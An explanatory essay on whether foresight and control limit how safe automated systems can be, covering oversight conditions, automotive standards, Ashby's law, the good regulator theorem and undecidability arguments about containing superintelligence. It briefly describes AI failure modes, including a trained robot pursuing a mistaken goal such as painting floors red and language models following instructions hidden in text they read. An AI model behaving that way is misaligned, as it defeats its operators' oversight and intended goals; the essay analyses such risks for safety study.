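# Foreseeability and controllability as limits on how safe an automated system can be made

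## What foreseeing and controlling a system's behaviour mean

According to one argument, a designer can make an automated system safer only as far as the designer can foresee what the system will do and control it. An automated system is any machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a thermostat, a driverless taxi or a chatbot. The designer is whoever decides how to build, train, test and release the system, whether one engineer or a company of thousands. The argument fits much of ordinary engineering. People disagree about whether the same limit applies to artificial intelligence, where companies release systems whose behaviour nobody wrote out in advance, and much of the disagreement depends on what "foresee" and "control" mean.

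Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on machine ethics, that an engineer designs a toaster by picturing bread and what the heating element will do to it. The purpose of making toast is in the engineer's mind, not in the machine, so if someone puts a cloth in the slot, the element heats it just as it would heat bread, and the cloth may catch fire. They describe a nuclear reactor in the same way. Its engineers envision specific events, such as a valve failing or the core growing hotter, and build the reactor so that none of these events ends in catastrophe.

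*System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), a paper on networked and autonomous machines, describes standard practice for critical systems. Engineers analyse potentially dangerous situations in detail before the system runs. For those the system can handle, they build in a response and provide enough resources for the worst case. They leave the rest to human operators.

### Foreseeability

Foreseeability is how far someone can anticipate a kind of behaviour or harm, given a stated method and amount of effort. The term means little unless both are specified. For example, an engineer with a wind tunnel and a month to spare can probably predict how a footbridge will move in a gale, but a passer-by cannot.

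*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this into a formula. Take some outcome that matters, such as whether a driverless car arrives safely, and call it V. Let H stand for everything on record about the system, its users and its tasks so far. A predictor p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible values of V, and a scoring rule S penalises it according to how far those probabilities lie from v, the value that actually occurs. The unpredictability Q of the system is then the smallest average penalty that any available predictor can reach:

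Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

The minimum is over a family of predictors that somebody could build within a budget b of data, computing power and time. Q may fall with a richer family or a bigger budget, even if the system has not changed.

The paper illustrates the point with six imaginary driving systems, A to F, which all have the same average performance, 62.5%, over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. A simple curve predicts A's failures well from windingness alone, and B's from fogginess alone. Predicting the failures of C and D takes both inputs, and even both together do not seem to help much for E and F. A passenger could therefore know before setting off whether to expect trouble in A but not in F, despite their equal average performance.

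Some unpredictability remains however many resources go into forecasting. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a forecaster who knows this gives heads a 70% chance. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, the average penalty is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Better methods cannot lower it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the coin's own randomness. A low Q also does not mean that a system is safe, since a car that crashes on every trip has zero unpredictability.

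Foreseeability also depends on the level of description. A person might try to predict the exact act (this taxi will brake at this corner), the kind of outcome (the taxi will deliver its passenger unhurt) or the frequency (so many collisions per million miles). Predicting correctly at one level does not guarantee doing so at another. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its individual moves but had good grounds to expect winning positions. Similarly, an insurer has a fair idea of how many houses in a city will burn next year but does not know which ones. The time horizon matters too, since forecasting the next trip is a different task from forecasting the next five years.

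An event is unforeseen if nobody anticipated it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have anticipated it with the methods available. People often confuse the two after an accident, when the cause looks obvious. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. Engineers may well be able to explain the failure afterwards, but that does not mean they could have anticipated it.

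### Controllability

Controllability is how far someone can prevent, stop or redirect a system's behaviour in time to avert harm. Doing so requires a means to act, information to act on, and enough time.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets separate conditions for the means and the information a human overseer needs. The means, called causal power, depend on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions officer using a program that ranks university applicants may need only the authority to disregard its ranking. Overseers have no causal power if the stop button does not work or if their workplace ignores their decisions by default. The information, called epistemic access, includes what state the system is in, what danger is near and which interventions would help. It has to be sufficient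 for the purpose but not perfect. Sterz and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to carry out a chosen action and must want to reduce the risk. Their example is someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

Car makers' engineers include time in their definition of controllability, although it is not one of the four conditions above. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, is based on ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The entry defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through "the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside help. These people may be passengers or bystanders as well as the driver. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human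 oversight, likewise distinguishes whether the overseer is able to act from whether any intervention is workable in the situation, which depends partly on how urgent the situation is.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as running in a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and use a thermostat to show why speed matters. A thermostat that measures a room's temperature once a year has every part of the loop but cannot keep the room comfortable. A heater too weak for a blizzard also fails. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people might keep control of their food supply without commanding every machine involved in it. The safety argument needs the narrower sense, control over a particular behaviour of a particular system.

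Designers can exercise this kind of control in advance, so nobody has to be standing by. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists examples: a boiler valve that releases steam when the pressure gets too high, a dead man's handle that stops a train if the driver falls asleep, and the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor in a critical situation.

Foresight and control can come apart, as four everyday cases show.

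| | Someone can act in time | Nobody can act in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | Pressure rises in a steam boiler, and the safety valve opens. | Forecasters see a storm coming two days ahead, and nobody can stop it. |
| **Unforeseen** | A factory robot develops a fault that nobody had thought of, and a worker presses the stop button. | A cloth catches fire in a toaster while the kitchen is empty. |

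Most real cases are less clear-cut. Nobody can stop the storm, but people warned of it can leave, so the harm is more controllable than the weather. Nobody foresaw the robot's specific fault, but whoever fitted the stop button foresaw that the arm might need stopping. The button helps only if the worker notices the fault and a stopped robot is less dangerous than a moving one.

Engineers call that last condition a safe state, a condition into which someone can put a system to avoid harm. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), again following ISO 26262, defines it as an operating mode, after a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". For a train, the safe state is usually standing still. A driverless taxi can stop at the kerb, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and an airliner at cruising height cannot stop at all. How useful a stop button is therefore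 depends on whether the system can reach a safe state.

### Hazards, uncertainty and the operating domain

A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes the standard's looser definition, "a potential source of harm", and its scope, which covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction. The first definition also includes hazards that arise when every part works as intended, as when a working toaster sets a cloth on fire. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, imagines two driverless cars that are identical except for their paint, one bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey car has more accidents because pedestrians do not see it as easily, and an engineer who examined only the software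 would find no difference between the two.

Hansson uses decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty to discuss how likely a hazard is once a designer has found it. A decision is made under risk if the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, as in roulette. It is made under uncertainty if those probabilities are unknown or known too imprecisely to use, as when someone chooses between two dinner parties, or if some of the outcomes themselves are unknown. Hansson thinks pure risk hardly exists outside textbooks, and that people who say they are deciding under risk have usually simplified the problem. An engineer may have a reliable failure rate for a component from past experience but not know whether it holds in a new setting. Human reactions are even harder to assign probabilities to. Drivers with better brakes have tended to drive faster or brake later, and nobody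 could have worked out a meaningful probability of that from the design of the brakes.

Designers can avoid some hazards by restricting a system to an operating domain, the set of conditions in which they intend it to work, such as certain roads in certain weather. A regulator can narrow this domain. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to the permit of the driverless taxi company Waymo, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that in a separate incident one had moved to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that the construction incidents caused no collisions or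 injuries. The restriction removed freeways from the cars' operating domain, but they could still drive on city streets.

People choose a system's operating domain and can make it too wide. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a counterpart that can be measured, the validity envelope. It is the largest set of cases in which the system's expected performance stays above a chosen threshold and a predictor's error stays below another. Driving system A fails more often on winding roads, so its envelope would leave out the most winding ones, and a designer could set the operating domain to match. Nobody has a predictor good enough to find the envelope's boundary for E and F.

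### Programmed and trained systems

In a programmed system, people write the rules that turn inputs into actions, so an engineer who wants to know why a lift door opened can look for the line of code that opened it. The designer of a trained model instead writes a training procedure, which influences the model's behaviour without specifying it directly. The designer chooses a structure, usually a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. The designer also chooses the data and an objective, a formula that scores the model's outputs. Training then changes the numbers little by little to improve the score. For a language model, the basic objective is to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing, and further rounds of training reward the kinds of answer the designer prefers.

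Anyone with access to the finished model can read every number in it and still not understand them. Héder calls this barrier between engineers and their creation opacity, and notes that it exists even though the details of software are knowable "down to the last bit". Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a bank whose program for screening mortgage applications turns down black applicants even though it never sees applicants' race. If the program learned a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no tests, an auditor might find that it relies on addresses in poor districts, but if it is a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be nearly impossible.

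Some systems keep training after release. Winfield (2017), in *Part 1*, the first post in a series on autonomous systems, observed that safety-critical systems such as aircraft autopilots did not learn, because certifiers assumed that a system they had approved would never change. A designer can satisfy that assumption by freezing the model's parameters before release, so that the certifier examines the same model the public will use. But freezing the parameters does not make them easier to interpret, so the designer of a trained model has to rely much more on testing to foresee what it will do.

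## The case that safety can go no further than foresight and control

The argument that foresight and control limit safety starts from what a designer has to do to reduce a harm on purpose. It runs as follows:

1. A designer who deliberately reduces a harm does so through some measure that prevents it, stops it or makes it less severe.
2. To choose such a measure, the designer needs some idea of the harm.
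3. The measure helps only if a person or a built-in mechanism can carry it out in time.
4. Therefore a designer can make a system safer only as far as the designer can foresee what it will do and control it.

The argument's strength depends on what "safer" means in its conclusion. The conclusion could limit actual safety, which is how rarely a system does harm, whatever anyone knows about it. It could instead limit assured safety, which is what someone can justifiably claim beforehand about how rarely the system will do harm. Or it could limit only the improvements that a designer makes deliberately.

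The claim that safety can go no further than foresight and control is too strong if it is about actual safety, because a system can be safe by luck. If a manufacturer painted Héder's driverless car yellow rather than grey because yellow cars sell well, it would make the car safer without foreseeing anything about pedestrians. A hazard nobody thought of may also never cause harm, because the conditions for it never occur together. The premises concern only what a designer does on purpose, so they cannot rule out this kind of luck.

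The limit on assured safety is more plausible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend a version of it in their entry to an essay contest on the risks of advanced AI. They imagine a very capable system that turns out after its release to pose no threat, perhaps because intelligence is somehow connected to moral virtue. If nobody knew this before the release, they write, the system "wasn't safe in the sense required". Claiming in advance that a system is safe does require some kind of forecast, but the forecast can be coarse. A long enough record of a fleet's accidents can support a claim about its accident rate even if nobody has listed the causes. The limit therefore holds if forecasting an accident rate counts as foresight, but not if foresight requires identifying every hazard.

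The premises most directly support a limit on deliberate improvement, since nobody can try to prevent a harm without some idea of it. It is unclear how specific that idea has to be. Whoever fitted the stop button to the factory robot had foreseen only that the arm might need stopping. If that counts as foresight, the limit is true but rules out very little. If the designer has to foresee the particular fault, the limit rules out a great deal, but the stop button is a counterexample.

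### A simple model of the harm that remains

A small calculation shows how foresight and control work together. Suppose that hazard i, which the designer has foreseen, would cause rᵢ harms per million hours if nobody did anything about it, and that the designer's measures prevent a fraction cᵢ of those harms. Each hazard j that the designer has not foreseen causes uⱼ harms per million hours. The residual harm R, which remains after all the designer's work, is then

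R = Σ (1 − cᵢ) rᵢ + Σ uⱼ

A hypothetical machine would cause 100 harms per million hours without controls, 90 from foreseen hazards and 10 from unforeseen ones. Controls that prevent 95% of the foreseen harms leave 4.5 of them, for a total of 14.5. Preventing 99% lowers the total to 10.9, and preventing all of them still leaves 10. The designer could instead look for more hazards. The lower row of the table gives the totals if this search finds the hazards behind half of the unforeseen harms.

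| Harms per million hours before any controls | Total with 95% control | Total with 99% control | Total with perfect control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 foreseen, 10 unforeseen | 14.5 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 95 foreseen, 5 unforeseen | 9.75 | 5.95 | 5 |

With the longer list of hazards, 95% control does slightly better than perfect control did with the shorter one. If the designer controls every foreseen hazard equally well, the formula reduces to R = T(1 − cf), where T is the total without controls and f is the share of it the designer has foreseen. Because c and f are multiplied, neither reduces harm if the other is zero. For the machine with 95% control and 90% foresight, one more percentage point of foresight removes 0.95 harms, and one more point of control removes 0.9.

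Harper proposed a rule of thumb with the same structure in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000). A system's surroundings impose some risk on it however well it works. Harper suggested that once this risk dominates, it may not be worth pushing the probability of internal failures below about a tenth of that risk. If the 10 unforeseen harms played the same role, the designer of the invented machine could stop once the foreseen hazards caused fewer than one harm per million hours, which 99% control already achieves.

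The designer cannot put the figure of 10 into the formula before release, because it stands for hazards that nobody has thought of. At 95% control, a second machine with the same foreseen hazards and no unforeseen ones would cause 4.5 harms instead of 14.5. The second machine would be safer, but both designers would have the same list of hazards, so neither could use it to justify a stronger safety claim than the other.

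The model also exaggerates the limit because it leaves out any effect of the designer's measures on unforeseen hazards. A stop button, for example, may work against a fault that nobody expected. But the model is too optimistic about control measures, which can add hazards of their own, as when better brakes led people to drive faster.

### Hazard analysis in engineering

Much of safety engineering consists of identifying hazards that had not been foreseen and then controlling them. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they start from each component and ask how it could fail and what would happen next. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to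 *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a traditional safety case breaks a claim about a whole aircraft's controls down into claims about its parts and procedures. This works because the parts behave predictably, giving the same outputs for the same inputs.

Harper describes how aviation authorities set a limit on how often failures may occur in the controls of large aircraft. These aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, and failures of their own systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The authorities assumed that a new type of aircraft might have around a hundred system failures that could cause such an accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives each failure a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in a billion flying hours. The limit therefore depends on a guess about how many dangerous failures there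 are. If an aircraft had two hundred and its engineers had found only half, each of the hundred they knew about could meet the limit while the others went unchecked.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4, according to how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
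- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3, with C3 for events in which drivers and other people would find it hardest to avoid the harm.

Together the ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and test the parts involved, on a scale from A to D. An event with the worst rating on all three scales requires level D, and lowering any one rating by a step reduces this to level C. Events that nobody thought of are not rated. Exposure and controllability correspond roughly to the rate and the control fraction in the simple model, which ignores severity by counting all harms alike.

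ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as intended. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes how engineers using a draft of ISO 21448 divide the situations a system might meet into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. They try to enlarge the known safe area by reducing the known unsafe area and finding as many new unsafe situations as a given amount of effort allows. The paper's example of a situation that was very hard to anticipate is a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and a truck. The truck's white colour, its height, its angle to the car and the brightly lit sky behind it all contributed, and this combination was very rare.

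In ISO 21448, the unknown safe area contains the situations in which a system is safe by luck. A car does no harm in these situations, but they don't count toward its assured safety until engineers have examined them. Under the standard, the goal is therefore to increase assured safety, and the result depends on how much effort engineers put into searching.

The search continues after approval. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, gives the example of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. As manufacturers gave the pumps more sophisticated software, they were involved in 56,000 recorded incidents between 2005 and 2009 in the United States alone, including injuries and deaths. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices there, responded by suggesting that manufacturers validate their software and write explicit safety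 cases. It also began consulting them earlier in product design.

### The design advice that follows

If safety depends on what designers can foresee and control, they should build systems that make both easier. One way is to narrow the operating domain, which can remove unforeseen hazards along with foreseen ones. A delivery robot that works only in dry weather cannot slip on ice, even if its designer never thought about ice. Rueß and Burton suggest restricting what the AI part of a system may do, so that people can control it more easily or its failures become rarer or less severe. Keeping the delivery robot to walking pace would make collisions less severe and give people more time to step aside.

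Designers can also choose parts they can inspect. Winfield thought in 2017 that the opacity of neural networks might be impossible to overcome, but he pointed out that designers could avoid it by using other kinds of AI, though progress would be slower. Harper had gone further in 2000, endorsing advice that several safety engineers had given on a mailing list to anyone who then had to put AI into a safety-critical system. The first step was to redesign the system to work without the AI. If the customer refused, the next was to isolate the AI behind conventional components that could block its dangerous outputs. If that was impossible too, the last was to withdraw from the project.

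The third piece of advice is to freeze a system after certification. Many companies that build on AI cannot be sure of doing this because their products often depend on a language model that another firm maintains and may change without notice, as Lee and colleagues note. Even when the designer controls every part, freezing the system does not stop its surroundings from changing. A frozen driving system may still meet new kinds of vehicle or new road layouts that its certifiers did not consider.

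Following any of this advice makes a system less useful. A hospital might want a pump that adapts to each patient, and a taxi company might want cars that can drive in the rain. Rueß and Burton think that conventional safety standards can cover a system designed this way, but only if it is fairly simple, with some machine learning added. The approach gives up the autonomy and learning that lead people to use AI.

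### Why AI does not fit ordinary assurance

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering relies on a responsible human to take over when something goes wrong, on behaviour regular enough to test, on a well-defined operating context and on a complete specification written before the system runs. They use automatic emergency braking in a car to show how AI undermines these assumptions. The system has to brake faster than any human could react, so handing over to the driver is no help. It also has to recognise objects on roads that nobody can describe completely in advance. Engineers use machine learning because its camera images are too varied and noisy for hand-written rules, but the learned component adds errors of its own.

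The specification is often missing as well. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cyclist, so engineers supply examples and use training to find a rule. The gap is larger for language models, because their training objective is only to predict text. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what such a model can do after training it. Some weaknesses, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in the text the model reads, appear only in tests that resemble real use. Many tasks also have no agreed correct answer to test against. Developers then argue that the model does no worse than the people or software it would replace, which is a weaker claim than saying it meets a specification.

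Smith adds that people may not know everything they were relying on a human for. Older infusion pumps stayed within preset limits, and a clinician judged whether a dose was dangerous. Some pumps are now starting to assess that themselves. Several pumps and clinicians may treat the same patient at once, in a combination that is missing from a pump's training data.

The aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours rests on a similar assumption. It covers failures in carrying out the pilots' commands, while the pilots remain responsible for everything that depends on weather, traffic and judgement. Those other causes account for about 90% of fatal accidents. An autonomous aircraft would take over the pilots' responsibilities, and Harper thought it an open question whether anyone could ever show that its autonomous behaviour met the same limit.

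These problems make it harder to justify the claim that an AI system is safe, but they do not show that it does more harm than the person or machine it replaces. A driverless car might have fewer accidents than a human driver even if its makers struggled to write a convincing safety case for it.

### Is prediction more basic than alignment?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can solve alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose values match human ones, without first solving the prediction problem. Many researchers see alignment as the central problem of AI safety. The argument for putting prediction first starts with a target set, the set of outcomes that count as acceptable, whatever the path to them. It might contain every future in which humanity survives, or only those in which a system never lies to its operators. To ensure that a system's actions lead to outcomes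 in this set, somebody has to be able to predict whether they will, or at least whether they will make such outcomes more likely. On Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view, alignment requires prediction too, because knowing that a system has the right values also means knowing what it will work towards.

An obvious objection is that knowing a system's goals is enough, as it was for the programmers of Deep Blue, who could expect winning positions without foreseeing its moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody needs to predict every action. They reply that the objection assumes knowledge of the system's utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes by how strongly the system prefers them, and they consider three accounts of what such a function is:

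- It may just summarise how the system behaves, in the sense that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them. In that case nobody can use it to predict the behaviour without arguing in a circle.
- The system may have learned it in training. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to solve labyrinths, or it may have learned to prefer red ground, in which case it might start painting the floor once it has access to red paint. Finding out which already requires a prediction about new situations.
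- Engineers may have written it into the system directly. Knowing it would then solve the prediction problem, but the most capable systems do not work this way, and the two philosophers see no sign that future ones will.

The reply shows that goals are no substitute for evidence about behaviour. It also narrows the disagreement. If researchers found a reliable way to read a trained system's goals from its internal workings, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would say this nearly solved the prediction problem, while their opponents would say it made prediction unnecessary. Both sides accept that somebody has to know whether the outcomes will fall in the target set.

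The argument also depends on what "solve" means. A designer might, by luck, train a system that has good values without being able to show that it does. The argument therefore shows that prediction is needed to know that a system has the right values, but leaves open whether it is needed for the system to have them. This supports the limit on assured safety.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set a high standard for that kind of safety. They would accept a probabilistic prediction only if its error provably stays within a stated margin, because they think human survival is among the stakes. They also suspect that highly intelligent systems may be impossible to predict, partly because no such system could predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty. Even a perfect prediction would not be enough for safety, since someone who foresees a harm still needs a way to prevent it.

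### What control requires

The best-known account of how much a controller must be able to do comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. The Cybernetics Society quotes the short version of his law of requisite variety as "only variety can destroy variety". Variety here means the number of different states something can be in or actions it can take. If a controller responds the same way to two different disturbances, the results will generally differ, so it needs a separate response for each disturbance to keep the result constant.

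Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as an inequality:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

E is the quantity that the controller is trying to keep steady, D is the set of disturbances, and R is the set of available responses. K is buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a response, as thick walls do for the temperature of a house. If variety, V, is measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, eight kinds of disturbance have a variety of 3 and two responses have a variety of 1. Without buffering, the results then have a variety of at least 2, so there are at least four different results. To get the same result every time, the controller would need eight responses.

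According to Principia Cybernetica, a controller can have less variety than the disturbances it faces. People often conclude otherwise because they leave out the buffering. One example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, although it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. The article also recommends giving a system as many responses as possible, to prepare it for unforeseeable events as well as foreseeable ones. If this works, a designer can prepare for events without having foreseen them, which counts against the argument that foresight limits safety.

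A response is of little use, however, unless the controller chooses it at the right time. Chin and colleagues distinguish between the variety of what a system can do and the variety of what it will do, and they take Ashby's law to be about the second. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if its settings never let it run at full power, the room will still get cold. They add that no system can have enough variety for every possible disturbance, and that designers cannot always know in advance how much variety a system will need, especially where social conditions change.

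An accident at Warsaw airport on September 14, 1993 shows what can happen when a system has no safe response. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in severe weather, moving so fast that its wings still produced considerable lift and its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels. The brakes did not engage until the weight had settled, and by then too little runway remained for the aircraft to stop. In Harper's opinion the design was not at fault, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. The system could only brake or delay braking, and on this account both were dangerous. Taking off again might have avoided the accident, but that decision belonged to the pilots, whom air traffic control had misinformed about the wind. Harper concluded that a system's surroundings can set a minimum level of risk even when the system makes no wrong decisions.

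### The good regulator theorem

A controller also needs information. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that it needs a model of whatever it controls. In their set-up, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine between them. They measure the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes,

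H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes this number as small as possible. The theorem is that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the state, R = h(S), so that each state always gets the same response.

To see how the proof works, suppose a system is equally likely to be in either of two states. In one, the regulator always produces outcome A. In the other, it chooses with equal probability between a response that leads to A and one that leads to B. A then occurs 75% of the time and B 25%, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the regulator always picks the response that leads to A, the entropy falls to zero. Conant and Ashby show that whenever a regulator's random choice leads to different outcomes from the same state, moving probability towards the more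 common outcome lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between responses that have the same outcome, and it becomes simpler if it always uses one of them.

This is a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. Their definition of a good regulator also differs from the everyday one. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. It would kill anyone in the room, but it regulates well by Conant and Ashby's definition because its outcomes have very low entropy.

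The theorem's use of the word "model" is a bigger problem. A regulator that gives the same response in every state satisfies R = h(S), but Harwood sees no sense in calling it a model of anything. Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator would also qualify if it merely copied a complex system's state to its output. The proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the state, so the regulator never has to work anything out. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that a definition this permissive provides no evidence that controllers need internal models.

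Commentators also disagree about whether the theorem covers ordinary thermostats. Conant and Ashby thought it applied to devices that respond to errors in the outcome as well as to those that respond to the cause of a disturbance. In a comment on Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway argues that it does not cover a room thermostat, because the thermostat measures the temperature it controls and needs no information about the weather. Other commenters reply that the theorem can be applied to a thermostat one time step at a time.

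Conant and Ashby's discussion of the two kinds of regulation bears more directly on safety. They observe that a cow's brain can respond to a fall in blood temperature by increasing heat production, but only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air sooner, so the body can react before its temperature drops. A regulator that responds only to errors always lets some of them happen. This is acceptable when the error is a slightly cold room, but not when the first error is a fatal crash.

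Later authors have proved results about something closer to a real model. Wentworth shows that a regulator has to keep such a model if it makes the best possible decisions, remembers information that arrives before the decision, stores as little of that information as it can, and can face enough different problems depending on later events. What it stores is then equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weaker requirement, that the regulator and its surroundings stay within an acceptable set of states indefinitely. It proves that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial and another observer might attribute different ones.

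Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the original theorem to argue that overseeing a highly intelligent AI without a proven method of prediction would defeat its own purpose. They take the theorem to imply that the overseeing system must have the same structure as the AI, which would make it about as complex and as hard to predict. The theorem does not imply this, because the function h can give the same response to many different states. A fuse melts whenever the current gets too high, whatever has gone wrong in the appliance, and it is far simpler than most of the appliances it protects. But it does need a signal that separates dangerous states from harmless ones, and its designer had to know that a high current was such a signal. An overseer of an AI system likewise needs a signal that separates the behaviour it should stop from the behaviour it should allow.

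## The case that capable systems cannot be fully predicted

Engineers can read a program's code before anyone runs it, but there is a mathematical limit on how far this lets them foresee what the program will do. Computability theory, which studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out, shows that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. Some writers infer that nobody can ever fully predict a highly capable AI system, and a few add that nobody should build one. Others accept the mathematics but think it has little bearing on any particular system.

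### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts down from ten, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. The halting problem is to find a procedure that, for every program and input, determines in finite time whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why capable systems cannot be fully predicted, using the example of a librarian whose catalogue states whether each book will have a sequel. One author promises to retire if the catalogue predicts a sequel to their book and to start one immediately if it does not, so the catalogue is wrong about that book either way.

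Suppose a checker, Halts(p, x), could always determine correctly whether program p stops on input x. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and runs Halts(p, p). If the result is "stops", D loops forever, and if the result is "runs forever", D stops. When D runs on its own code, the checker's result about D is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

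A program can be shown to stop by running it until it does, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will run forever.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to all non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour, meaning those that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of this kind. Examples include whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether it ever harms anyone. The theorem does not apply to whether the code is shorter than a hundred lines, because that depends only on the program's text.

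### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied these results to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. In the paper's scenario, someone wants to run such a system only when it will do no harm, and so needs a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if program R, given data D about the state of the world, would harm humans, and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if the answer is "true" and lets it run if the answer is "false".

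To show that nobody can write Harm, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes another program T and an input I, runs T on I inside the computer, and then runs a routine that harms people. The argument has five steps:

1. Running T on I harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world.
2. If T stops, HaltHarm moves on to the harmful routine. If T never stops, it never gets there.
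3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if, and only if, T stops on I.
4. If Harm always returned the right result for HaltHarm, it would also reveal whether T stops, for every T and every I.
5. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This result concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system could simulate any program and carry out at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a system in every case.

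Even a tiny program can be hard to predict. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with only five internal states that takes 47,176,870 steps before it stops. An observer who gave up after 47 million steps might have concluded that it would run forever. Undecidability means that no single method can determine whether a machine will stop for machines of every size. It does not rule out settling the question for machines of a given size, but the methods have to become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

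Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people manage without strict guarantees. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not start a chain of events that launches a missile, yet people use their phones every day. They write that even the best method of deciding whether a machine is harmful would in practice have an error rate, which might be arbitrarily small but not zero.

### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

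Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same construction works for calculators. Someone could write a program that behaves like a calculator only if another program stops, so no general procedure can pick out all the programs that behave like calculators. Engineers still build reliable calculators, because they do not need a procedure that works for every program.

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden make a similar objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, a designer only has to predict the behaviour of one program, and can write it in a way that makes this easier. Engineers have used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, on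 software as complicated as an operating system.

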